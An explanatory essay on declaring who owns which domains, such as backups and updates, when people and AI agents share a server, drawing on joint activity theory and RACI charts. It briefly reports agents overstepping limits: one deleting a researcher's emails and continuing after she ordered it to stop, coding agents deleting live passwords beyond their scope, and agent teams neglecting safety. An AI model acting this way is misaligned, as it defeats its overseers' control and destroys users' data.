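# Declaring who owns which parts of a system when humans and AI agents share it

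## Why permission does not settle whose job something is

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software that runs it, that takes actions in a system over many steps. When people and agents can change the same system, somebody has to settle who does which work. One way is to write an ownership declaration, a record all parties can read that lists the owner of each domain and what the others should do about that domain. A domain is a bounded set of recurring decisions and changes, such as scheduling, updates or backups. Its owner is the person, agent or program whose job is to decide and act there.

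Suppose the administrator of a small company's server set up two timers years ago, one to start a backup every night and one to install updates every Sunday. The administrator now gives an agent full permissions on the machine and asks it to "keep the server healthy". The agent adds its own backup job and update script, perhaps because it overlooked the timers, or because it found them but could not tell whether anybody still relied on them. The system accepts every command because permission determines only what a party can technically do, not who owns the work. Nobody has broken a rule, but the server is worse off because it now has duplicate backup and update jobs.

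### Four ways for shared work to fail

On a server like this one, both parties might do the same job, neither might do it, one might undo the other's work, or each might wait for the other.

With some databases, a second backup job can make data harder to recover. Many administrators save time with differential backups, which store only what has changed since the last full backup. SQLskills' *BACKUP WITH COPY_ONLY*, an article from a database training firm, describes a case set in October 2007, with a full backup at midnight and a differential one every four hours. At 10:29 a.m., a developer took another full backup to get a copy of the data, restored it and then deleted the backup. From then on, the scheduled differential backups recorded changes since the deleted backup. When the storage failed at 7 p.m., the administrator could recover the data only up to 8 a.m., losing eleven hours of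 it instead of three. A reader pointed out that backups of the transaction log, the running record of changes, would have saved the rest, and the writer agreed. Microsoft's *Copy-only backups* confirms that an ordinary backup usually affects how later ones can be restored, and describes a special kind that doesn't disrupt the schedule. The developer had all the permission needed. An agent that makes its own full backups and deletes the old ones could cause the same problem every week.

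Duplicate work repeats what another party has done or is already set to do, and coding agents produce a good deal of it. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests (proposed code changes) by five coding agents. In 142 of them, a little under a quarter, the maintainers pointed to another pull request that already made the change. That share covers only rejected pull requests, and projects accepted about 71% of the 33,596 in the full collection. The count also does not separate repeats of a person's work from repeats of an agent's.

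Undoing each other's work is worse than repeating it. Suppose the administrator's Sunday update deliberately keeps the database program at an old version because the company's website fails with the new one. The agent's script finds the outdated program and upgrades it, and the website goes down. The administrator restores the old version by hand, and the script upgrades it again the next night. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, list this among five types of conflict: an agent pursuing a stated goal runs into a setting that somebody applied manually and never expressed as a goal. The agent has no counterpart to negotiate with, only the setting. They propose either stating the constraint as a goal, so that the agent can take account of it, or setting which side takes precedence. They also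 warn that some conflicts appear only in the running system, such as when an antenna tilt improves coverage until a power-saving feature cancels the gain.

Sometimes nobody does the job at all. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer at the software hosting company deleted about 300 GB from the database directory on the wrong server before stopping the command. When the team looked for the daily backups, the storage bucket was empty. The backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version for the database, and the mail system had been rejecting the error messages. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier for a test. By its own estimate, it lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. GitLab wrote that nobody had tested the backups regularly because "there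 was no ownership", and its list of repairs includes assigning an owner for data durability. The small company could easily end up with untested backups too, if its administrator thinks that "healthy" covers test restores and its agent sees a backup timer and checks nothing else.

Agents leave such gaps among themselves too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, but no program could meet both that and the cost goal. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the percentage of cases caught was about 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6 the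 difference was about one point, so the effect varied widely between models. The Mythos Preview teams ran the complete program on real data less often than the single agent did, and were less likely to fix the harm they found.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and giving the team a written safety specification closed the gap on this task. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not. The same combination was also the most reliable on another task, a news recommender, though the gap there was smaller and lapsed responsibility explained it less well. The teams included no humans. The lead also received authority along with the title, so the experiment cannot show how much the title alone would help.

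Finally, each party may wait for the other. For example, an agent installs a security update that needs a restart and waits for the administrator to choose a time, while the administrator assumes the agent will restart the server when convenient. Both know the restart is needed, but neither does it, so the server runs for weeks with the vulnerability the update was meant to fix.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) produced stalls of this kind with an old puzzle. Five diners sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each diner needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When the models moved simultaneously, 25% of runs stalled with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random moves. Taking turns fixed the problem for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still stalled in 60% of runs and spent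 about 36% of its moves in those runs waiting. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model also tested with a prompt that told even-numbered diners to take the right fork first and odd-numbered diners the left, and none of its 20 runs with that prompt stalled. These models have since had successors, and the puzzle is very different from managing a server, but here the stalls ended because the prompt settled in advance which fork each diner should take first, with no change in the model's capability.

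### What an owner is and is not

In everyday speech, people don't distinguish ownership from permission, accountability (answering for the result, even if someone else does the work) or legal property. But someone can easily have one of these without the others. Suppose a larger firm arranges its server updates as follows.

| Party | Owns the updates | Has permission to install them | Accountable for the result | Legal owner of the machine |
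|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that decides on updates but has a read-only account and passes each one to a technician | Yes | No | No | No |
| Web developer who keeps a full-control password for emergencies | No | Yes | No | No |
| Head of department, who has no login and leaves the decisions to the agent | No | No | Yes | No |
| Leasing company that rents out the machine | No | No | No | Yes |

In practice, the party that owns something often also has permission to change it or answers for it. The administrator of the small server owns the backups, has permission to change them and probably answers for them too, which may be why the distinction seldom comes up until a second party is involved. Responsibility charts give the accountable person a separate role because they divide work among several people.

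The literature on agents also uses "ownership" to mean owning the agent itself. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "owner" for whoever keeps an agent running and can shut it down, and "mandate" for what the agent is entitled to do on someone's behalf. A software vendor might own the agent on a server in this sense while the administrator owns the backups, so knowing who can switch the agent off isn't enough to work out who runs the nightly backup.

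Okutomi (2026), in *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols*, comes closer to ownership of a domain. The proposal distinguishes between the participant with continuing responsibility for a task, the authenticated sender of a command, and the execution. An action can succeed without fulfilling the responsibility behind it. For example, the agent's backup job may finish without an error every night and still leave the company with no backup that anyone has tried to restore.

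### What tighter permissions can and cannot do

Taking permissions away from the agent would only partly fix the trouble on the server. If the administrator made the backup folder and the timers read-only for the agent, the agent could no longer overwrite the existing job, but it could still start a second one in another folder. An "access denied" message looks the same whether the administrator runs the job every night or nobody has run it since last year, so the agent learns that it may not do something without learning whether anyone does it. Permission settings also can't show that nobody tests the backups.

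Approval prompts, which make the agent ask a person before it takes a step, leave much the same gap. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About two thirds of those who answered the questions on permissions were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. That is a sensible check, but a request to create a backup job fits the task "keep the server healthy", whoever owns the backups. Fewer than half thought they read requests carefully, and about a fifth approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Who owns the backups is part of what the user intended, and a prompt about a single command has no place to state it.

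Setting permission rules in advance did not help people stop an agent from overreaching in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In the experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") blocked less of this overreach than people who decided on each action separately, by 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the prompt appeared, and people had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went through. The rules covered kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would commit themselves more firmly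 on whose job something is.

Permissions do have one great advantage over declarations: they restrict even a person or agent that ignores the declaration. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to check with her before acting. It started removing emails from her actual inbox anyway, and carried on after she ordered it to stop. If the agent had lacked permission to delete, it could not have removed the messages even if it ignored her instruction.

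Stating an agent's scope in writing is still useful. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents go beyond harmless requests, for instance by deleting the only copy of a set of live passwords during a cleanup. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the scenarios when the prompt spelled out its scope, meaning the files, settings or tasks assigned to it, and in 17.1% when the prompt did not. Qu and colleagues consider such a prompt a flaw in a test, because the agent can check its actions against the text instead of working out the limits itself, but this is helpful for an administrator. The software around the model made a larger difference. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate of overstepping was 1.1% in a framework that stops to ask before continuing and 27.7% in a permissive one.

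The administrator therefore has reason both to write down that the nightly backup has an owner and to remove the agent's write access to it, in case the agent does not defer. Deferring means leaving an action to its owner, and telling or asking the owner where needed. To do this, an agent needs the judgement to know when asking is worth the interruption, and a declaration clear enough to act on.

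### A known problem without a standard answer

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, name the management of authority and commitments as one of five challenges. They observe that users usually state the outcome they want far more explicitly than who has authority over the steps. For example, a personal assistant with access to a calendar can probably move a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps should not cancel an important meeting, and if it asks about everything it is of little use. Connecting agents and tools does not by itself establish who is responsible for a subtask, or what should happen when a participant cannot keep a commitment. Referring the problem to a person also fails if that person lacks the time, context or expertise. Mirsky and colleagues want the software that coordinates agents to keep a list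 of responsibilities and open commitments alongside the state of the work, so that a failure leads to coordination and not just another call to the model. They draw on decades of research on teamwork and shared control, but report no trial of such a list.

No established standard exists for declaring who owns which domain. The practice draws on the responsibility charts of project management (RACI), the theory of how people carry out joint activities, and the ownership records in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The proposals by Janz and colleagues and by Okutomi are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Such drafts lapse after six months at most, and Okutomi calls the second one intentionally incomplete. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which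 the US standards institute NIST announced in February 2026, prioritizes agent identity, authorization and security. These areas cover who an agent is and what it may do, but an agent on the small server could meet the requirements in all three and still add a second backup job.

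## What people and machines need to know about each other to work together

When the agent on the small company's server added a second backup job, it did not know that the administrator still relied on the old timer, and the administrator did not know that the agent was unaware of this. Joint activity theory, which grew out of research on conversation, describes what people need to know about each other to avoid such mistakes. Automation researchers have since applied it to machines.

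### From conversation to joint activity

The psychologist Herbert Clark treated conversation as one kind of joint activity, in which people coordinate what they do. Clark and Brennan (1991) give the example of a piano duet in *Grounding in Communication*. The players have to coordinate the content, by choosing the same Mozart piece, and the process, by starting together and matching each other's tempo and loudness. Both kinds of coordination require common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions that people share.

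Two people can believe the same thing without having it as common ground. In *Using Language*, Clark (1996) imagines that he and his son both think they have agreed that he will be home at six. Each thinks so because he left the other a note, but the son never read his father's note and the father never got his son's. They have the same time in mind, but neither has good reason to think the other shares the belief.

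Clark therefore requires a shared basis, such as an agreement or a scene that both people can see. A statement *p* is common ground for a group if there is a basis *b* that meets three conditions:

1. Every member has information that *b* holds.
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information.
3. *b* indicates to every member that *p*.

Let *b* be an ownership declaration on the server, and *p* the statement that the administrator runs the nightly backup. If the agent never reads the declaration, the first condition fails. If the agent reads it but the administrator cannot tell that it has, the second fails. If the declaration contains only "storage: admin", the third may fail, because the agent cannot be sure that "storage" includes backups.

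A better-known definition requires each person to know *p*, to know that the other knows it, to know that the other knows that they know it, and so on forever. Clark rejects this as a description of what people have in their heads, because nobody could hold infinitely many beliefs. Three conditions are enough when people have a shared basis.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Clark's account to relay races, road traffic and football coaching, and then to automation. It set two criteria for a joint activity: the parties intend to work together, and what each one does depends on what the other does.

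To coordinate well, the parties must also be predictable to each other, have enough common ground, and be able to redirect each other when conditions change. In a relay race, the waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, which works only if the teammate's speed is predictable. The teammate can just shout "stick" because both know what the word means. If the teammate looks tired, the waiting runner can start more slowly.

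### The Basic Compact and the two-car convoy

These requirements rest on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to support coordination. The parties accept that they may have to relax some of their short-term goals. They also agree to acknowledge signals, repair misunderstandings they notice, and give notice before dropping out. They have to keep renewing this agreement as they work.

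They illustrate it with a convoy of two cars, simplified from an example by the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going nearly as far, so Bob can follow her. This works only if Alice knows he is behind her, because she has to slow down, stop weaving through traffic and give up a shorter route that would be hard to follow.

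Now suppose a friend makes the arrangement for them. The friend tells Alice that Bob will follow her, but Bob isn't sure that she agreed. If Alice turns down several side streets, Bob may conclude that she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him. Or Bob may take one wrong turn, and Alice may decide that he knows the way by now and drive off. In both cases, one of them takes an ambiguous move as a sign that the arrangement is over, because neither heard the other commit to it. If they had agreed directly, each would expect the other to signal before leaving, and neither would assume from a wrong turn that the arrangement had ended.

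An ownership declaration can easily end up being made through an intermediary, without the two parties confirming it with each other. Suppose a company's director writes "backups: administrator" in a file for the agent but doesn't ask the administrator, who has assumed that the agent now looks after the backups because it has full permissions. The agent follows the file and leaves the backups alone. When the backup timer fails, neither hears from the other, so the agent assumes the administrator is dealing with it, while the administrator thinks nothing is wrong.

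### How common ground fails without anyone noticing

Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground into three parts. Initial common ground is what the parties bring to the activity, including general knowledge, conventions and what they know of each other's habits. The public events so far are the history of the activity, including options that are no longer open. The current state is the situation in front of them, which often shows what needs doing next.

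An agent on the server may know plenty about backups in general and have full access to the current state, but know almost none of the history. For example, it can read the database's version number without knowing that the administrator chose the old version after the website failed.

Klein and colleagues repeatedly found a breakdown that starts when one party wrongly believes the other knows something. The other party doesn't ask about it, because it doesn't know there is anything to ask. The first party takes the lack of questions as confirmation and interprets everything that follows based on the mistaken belief. The error grows until something happens that makes no sense to one of them.

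In one of their cases, Gary asks his colleague Dave to repeat a talk in Vienna, and asks an assistant, Veronica, to send Dave "the presentation". She sends the slides. Gary also meant the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate file. Dave confirms that he has received the presentation, so Gary thinks the matter is closed. Only a chance conversation the day before the trip reveals that Dave is trying to put together the missing material himself.

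A flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami came closer to disaster. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead, agreed on a new route with the captain and got approval from air traffic control. The dispatcher then turned to about 30 other aircraft. When the flight entered the next control sector, the controllers there put it back on the original route. The captain accepted, assuming the controllers knew about the storms, but they didn't have complete weather data for that area. The dispatcher didn't know the route had been changed back. The storms trapped the aircraft, which circled until it ran low on fuel, and the crew decided to fly through the weather to land.

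All three parties had communicated, and at each step somebody had the authority to decide. But nobody told the dispatcher responsible for watching that flight's weather that the decision had changed. An agent that upgrades the database is in much the same position as the second group of controllers, because the system accepts the change and the reason for the old version is somewhere else.

Klein and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a pattern. The cases show how the breakdown happens, but not how often.

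Klein and colleagues describe four steps by which a message takes effect: the recipient notices it, reads it, understands it and acts on it. Someone who acts on a message has probably completed the earlier steps, but it is risky to assume that a recipient has understood a message just because it was sent. The researchers doubt that asking recipients to report back what they understood helps much. Veronica would have described the file she sent only if she had been unsure which files Gary wanted, and in that case she could have asked him. Klein and colleagues think it would have worked better for Gary to explain his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna.

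Putting information where everyone can see it does not show who has noticed it. In an Army exercise, an important event appeared on a large shared map, but the brigade commander still radioed one of his staff to point it out because he could not tell from the display whether the officer had noticed. Similarly, an ownership declaration in a shared folder does not show whether anyone has read it.

### What automation lacked as a team member

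In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) turned the theory into a list of challenges for designers. Each is below, with an example of what it could mean on the small server.

| Challenge for the agent | Example on the server |
|---|---|
| Enter into a Basic Compact | Warns the administrator when it cannot do its part |
| Model what others intend and do | Can tell routine maintenance from an emergency |
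| Be predictable | Installs updates when the administrator expects them |
| Be directable | Accepts new limits while it is working |
| Reveal its status and intentions | Shows what it is doing and what it will do next |
| Interpret others' signals | Treats a half-finished manual change as a sign that somebody is at work |
| Negotiate goals | Raises the conflict between updating the database and keeping the website running |
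| Plan collaboratively | Lets the administrator revise its plan along the way |
| Help to manage attention | Makes a failed backup more prominent than a successful one |
| Keep the cost of coordination down | Does not bury one decision under forty messages |

Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation that existed or was foreseeable at the time could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make. They thought a future agent might at best join a team as a young child or a novice can, taking language too literally and anticipating poorly. Their example was navigation services, which could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which landmarks the traveller already knows. They also cited the researcher William Clancey, who argued that "teamwork" is the wrong word for what machines do. They had some sympathy with this view but kept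 the word because it might help designers.

The best evidence they cite comes from aircraft cockpits. In a simulation study by Sarter and Woods, pilots programmed altitude limits for a landing and then changed the runway. The automation deleted the limits, although they still applied, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. A human co-pilot would have kept the limits in mind. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the other 14, 12 noticed too late to stop the aircraft from breaking the limits. An agent that starts a new session without the earlier conversation can lose an agreed limit in much the same way, so it is a good idea to keep the limit in a file.

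Cockpit automation could also hide trouble by compensating for it. As ice built up on a wing, the system corrected the aircraft's balance without alerting the crew. When it could correct no further, it handed control of a badly unbalanced aircraft to a surprised crew. Alarms only partly solved the problem, because designers tended to make them go off too early or too late.

"Literal-minded" describes today's language models less well than it described the automation of 2004, because they can read ordinary prose and ask what a person means. Coordination problems remain, though, as the stalls in the dining puzzle showed. *What a strong team looks like*, a training page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also recommends clear roles and the right access to information for teams of people and agents. It argues that these matter more once agents join, because the team completes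 tasks faster and mistakes have worse consequences. Although this is a vendor's advice rather than a test of the theory, it suggests that practitioners still run into the same problems.

### What this means for an ownership declaration

Klein and colleagues list each participant's roles and functions first among the kinds of knowledge a team needs to share. They did not write about ownership declarations, but their account and Clark's definition together imply four things that such a declaration would need.

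The agent and the administrator both have to know the current declaration. Having the agent read the file at the start of its work isn't enough if the administrator has never seen it or is looking at an older copy. The people named as owners also need to have agreed to the declaration, for the reason the convoy shows.

Each side also has to confirm to the other that it understands the declaration. Given the doubts about reporting back, an agent that replies "I have read the ownership file" has confirmed very little. A more useful reply would state what the agent will do: "I will not create or change backup jobs. If a nightly backup is missing, I will tell you the same morning." The administrator can then notice that the agent has left out test restores. Stating the purpose of an entry in the declaration also helps. An agent that knows the database stays at its old version because the website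 needs it can work out that a script to upgrade everything is a bad idea.

Under the Basic Compact, the person or agent who notices that the declaration is wrong tells the other, and then they correct it. Suppose it names the administrator as owner of the backups, but the agent finds that the backup timer last ran in March. If the agent silently takes over, the administrator will be wrong about who runs the backups, and if it defers and says nothing, the company will have no new backups.

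Finally, an owner who stops doing the work has to give notice. People may have good reasons to leave a joint activity, but according to Klein and colleagues, the activity breaks down when they leave without a signal and the others carry on as if nothing had changed. If an administrator moves to another job but is still listed in the file as owner of the backups, the agent keeps deferring to someone who is no longer there. Drivers rushing to a hospital can turn on their hazard lights to warn others that they may not follow the usual rules. A declaration could have a similar signal for temporary absence, such as "administrator away until Monday; ask the director about restarts".

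The parties also have to keep the time and effort they spend on coordination reasonable. A small company probably doesn't need a fresh confirmation every night. It would make more sense to confirm when the file changes, when a new agent starts, or when someone finds an entry that doesn't match the system.

### What a division of work leaves out

It is awkward to use this theory to support ownership declarations. Klein and colleagues call work parallel rather than joint when two researchers each write half of a paper and put the halves together at the end. A declaration that gives backups to the administrator and updates to the agent looks a lot like that arrangement. It doesn't specify how either party should adapt to the other, which is what most of the theory concerns.

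The big advantage of parallel work is that it needs less coordination. Klein and colleagues note that putting 24 runners on a 400-metre relay would be inefficient because every handover takes time. They also observe that some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they cannot manage complex interactions. A clean division of work may be wiser with an agent that reads signals poorly, even if a more capable pair could achieve more by working closely together.

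Few divisions separate the work completely. The agent's update may restart the server while the administrator's backup is running, just as changes to two separate program files can break each other. Even if the tasks never affect each other, the parties still have to keep to the division and tell each other when it changes. So a declaration needs to cover the points where domains meet as well as list the owners.

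*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for finding those points. It develops the theory in the two 2004 papers, which Bradshaw and Feltovich also worked on. It argues that allocating tasks cannot by itself produce collaboration, because it ignores how one party's actions depend on another's. A dependency is hard if the work cannot go ahead without help, and soft if help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when someone mentions that they are running late.

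Their main tool is a table for analysing interdependence. The designer breaks a job into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each one requires. One set of columns then describes a possible arrangement of the team, with a performer and one or more supporters, and further sets describe arrangements with a different performer. The designer rates each party by colour. For the performer, green means able to do the subtask, yellow not fully reliable, orange partly able but in need of help, and red unable. For a supporter, green means that help can improve efficiency, yellow that it can improve reliability, orange that it is necessary, and red that it is impossible.

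For backups on the server, with the agent as performer, part of such a table might look like this.

| Subtask | What it requires | Agent performs | Administrator supports | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files | Access to the disk | Green | Red | The agent works alone |
| Choose a quiet hour | Knowledge of working patterns | Green | Green | The administrator can save it time with a hint |
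| Check a restored copy | Ability to spot damaged data | Yellow | Yellow | The administrator can look at the result too |
| Decide which files matter | Knowledge of the business | Orange | Orange | The agent has to ask |

The designer then works out who needs to observe, predict or direct what. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already called for people to be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it. In the last row above, the administrator must be able to see which files the agent proposes to back up, change the list, and count on the agent to wait for an answer. The entry "backups: agent" includes none of this, but a few more words could add it, as in "backups: agent; administrator approves the list of files".

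Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. Johnson's team first tried to automate the grasp with a recorded script, but it often failed because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip. They then let the operator preview each step, and finally also change, repeat or skip it. In five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time.

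They won the contest with 52 points out of a possible 60, ahead of the second team's 39. We can't tell from the ranking how much of the win came from the design method and how much from the skill of the people who used it, and a robot hand is very different from a backup timer. The hose task still shows what a bare division of work can miss. The script put the robot in sole charge of grasping, but only the operator could check the grip.

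### The dispute over common ground

Some researchers doubt that common ground explains how people coordinate. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) tried to apply Clark's model of conversation to a recording of surgeons performing an abdominal operation with an endoscopic camera. They found the model difficult to use, concluded that common ground is "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism", and recommended that researchers describe joint activity without it. *Dissecting Common Ground*, an earlier study of surgery by Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues (2001), was less critical, finding that an older account by Clark and Marshall supplied useful vocabulary but left questions open. Feltovich, who later worked on joint activity theory with Klein, co-wrote the earlier study.

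*Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* (computer-supported cooperative work), by Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg, is the main reply. They report that Koschmann and LeBaron had two objections: nobody can observe common ground, directly or indirectly, and Clark neglected the physical surroundings people rely on. Nova and colleagues answer that most such criticism concerns the part of Clark's theory about spoken conversation. His broader model of joint activity includes explicit agreements and visible features of the situation, both of which an observer can record.

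They support this with a field study in which ten groups of three students searched their campus for a virtual object, using tablets to see each other's positions and write on a shared map. Each group had three minutes to plan beforehand. Afterwards, the players watched a replay and explained how they had known what their partners were doing. They mentioned the plan most often, followed by messages during the game. This is encouraging for written declarations, since the plan was an agreement about who would do what. But the evidence relies on players' recollections, and the study had no groups without a plan for comparison.

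The argument continued after the reply. In *The Trouble with Common Ground*, Koschmann (2016) directs the objection at Clark's 1996 model itself, including the definition with a shared basis, and argues that the model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges step by step as people interact.

A declaration doesn't depend on settling much of this. Whether or not common ground exists in people's minds, one can check whether the administrator approved the file, whether the agent stated what it would leave alone, and whether anyone corrected an entry that had become false. But Koschmann's objection matters for the wording. Veronica and Gary both thought they knew what "presentation" meant until Dave needed the handouts. The administrator and the agent could just as easily agree on who owns "backups" and discover only after a disk failure that only one of them had taken this to include test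 restores.

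## Assigning roles for each domain with a RACI chart

A responsibility chart lists specific activities, so two parties are less likely to mean different things by "backups". The usual form in project management is the RACI chart, a table with activities down the side and roles across the top. Each cell holds a letter for responsible, accountable, consulted or informed.

### The four roles and the rule of one accountable party

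Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a guide for managers, define the letters as follows.

- Responsible (R): does the work. Several parties can share an R, and the accountable party decides how much each of them does.
- Accountable (A): ultimately answers for the activity or decision, and can approve or veto it.
- Consulted (C): gives input before the final decision or action, in a two-way exchange.
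- Informed (I): hears about the decision or action afterwards, in a one-way message.

Smith and Erwin insist on exactly one A for each activity. Without an A, nobody faces any consequence when the job doesn't get done. Morgan (2017) points out in *How to Do RACI Charting and Analysis* that when an activity has several As, each accountable person feels entitled to the final say.

Other guides vary the rules. NMSU IT PMO's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026), from a university's IT project office, recommends that a task "usually" have one accountable role. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* requires an R on every row, discourages a second one and gives helpers a lower-case r. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for organisations that run many AI agents, allows two As on a row when both parties have to sign. This rule is clear,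 but an agent that needs both signatures has to wait for the slower one.

None of the letters means exactly "owner". The owner of a domain often has the R, but whoever has the A has the final veto. On the small company's server, the administrator owns the nightly backup even though a timer makes the copies, because the timer only carries out what the administrator decided. An ownership declaration based on a chart should also name the owner.

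### A chart for the small server

Smith and Erwin use charts to show work both as it is and as it should be. After the agent added its own backup and update jobs, a chart of the server's actual state might have looked like this.

| Domain | Administrator | Agent | Existing timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | A | R | R |
| Updates | A | R | R |
| Scheduling | A, R | | |
| Incident response | I | R | |

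The rows for backups and updates each have two Rs. A timer starts at its set hour whatever the agent has done, so the two Rs mean duplicate work here, whereas two people sharing a job could agree who will do it. Smith and Erwin suggest breaking such a row into more specific tasks. For example, the timer could keep making the nightly backup, and the agent could restore one backup a month to check that it works, which nobody does now.

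More than one role can have an R for the same action if repeating that action is harmless. In the AAM/5C chart, for example, three roles have an R for triggering the emergency stop, and it probably doesn't matter if two of them trigger it at once.

The incident response row has no A (accountable). The agent restarts the website when it fails and the administrator hears about it later, but nobody has the final say on whether to take the site offline after a break-in. When a row has no R (responsible), according to Smith and Erwin, everyone waits to approve, advise or be informed, and nobody takes the initiative. This happened with the restart that the agent and the administrator each left to the other.

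An empty cell could mean that the administrator decided the agent has no part in scheduling, or that the administrator never thought about it. *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice*, which charted 22 tasks in a health project, left a cell blank when a role had no part in the task. Contributors who disagreed or were unsure said so in a notes column instead of choosing a letter. A variant called RACIO adds an O for parties deliberately omitted. On the server, a dash could mean that a party has no part in the activity, and an empty cell could mean that nobody has decided yet and the agent should ask.

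The empty cell for scheduling looks like an oversight. If the administrator moves the backup to 3 a.m. without telling the agent, the agent may restart the server while the backup is running. Smith and Erwin warn that a row with no C or I can be a sign that people don't talk to each other and so act in parallel.

They also recommend starting each row with a verb. With that change and the others, the chart might become:

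| Activity | Administrator | Agent | Existing timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the nightly backup | A | I | R |
| Restore a backup each month to check that it works | A | R | – |
| Install the Sunday updates | A | I | R |
| Choose which programs stay at an old version | A, R | C | – |
| Restart the server after an update that needs it | A | R | – |
| Change when a scheduled job runs | A, R | C | – |
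| Restart the website when it goes down | A | R | – |
| Take the website offline after a suspected break-in | A, R | C | – |

The timers get only an R or a dash, because a program that starts at a fixed hour cannot answer questions or use reports. Their column is still useful because it shows the agent that the nightly job already exists and that the administrator still relies on it.

Smith and Erwin consider 10 to 25 activities a suitable scope for a chart, but they had whole business processes in mind. Eight rows are probably enough for one server. Morgan warns against excessive detail, such as charting who makes the coffee.

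### Turning the letters into behaviour

An agent that reads the chart in an instruction file needs to know what each letter requires it to do. The same letter leads to different behaviour depending on who has it.

| Letter | If the agent has it | If the administrator has it |
|---|---|---|
| R | The agent does the task as the row describes it and records what it did | The agent leaves the task alone, and tells the administrator if it seems undone |
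| A | The agent gives or refuses final approval and answers for the result | The agent obeys a veto and passes on decisions that the row does not cover |
| C | The agent answers questions before the change and points out problems | The agent asks before the change and waits for the answer |
| I | The agent reads the report after the change and adjusts its own work | The agent sends a report after the change and carries on |

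Asking for advice is different from asking for permission. Suppose the company's web developer has a C for the database version and objects to an upgrade. The agent should pass the objection to the administrator, because only the accountable party has a veto.

Smith and Erwin's definitions require the consulted party's input but don't say how long to wait for it or what to do without it, so an agent that follows the chart literally could wait all night for an administrator who is asleep. An entry with a C needs a deadline and a fallback, such as "if there is no answer by 6 a.m., postpone the change until tomorrow". A suspected break-in can't wait that long, so the administrator might authorize the agent in advance to take the site offline if nobody replies within ten minutes.

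Reports can also become a burden. Smith and Erwin ask whether everyone marked I (Informed) needs routine updates or only needs to hear about exceptions. The agent could report a failed test restore the same morning and list successful ones in a monthly summary.

### How developers divide work with coding agents

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied how people assign these roles in practice. They began with texts, mostly blog posts, that four well-known developers had published in 2025 about their work with coding agents. They labelled each paragraph by its main action or responsibility, grouped the labels into nine categories and then used RACI to assess the results.

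The humans were responsible (R) for nearly all tasks, especially those that laid the foundations for later work. The agent was responsible for a few, and the two shared responsibility for some others, such as research and understanding existing code. Developers could consult the agent, particularly about unfamiliar code, and had to keep it informed of everything important to the task. Under the mapping, "an agent can never be accountable for any task." All four developers considered answering for the result a professional duty that they could not delegate.

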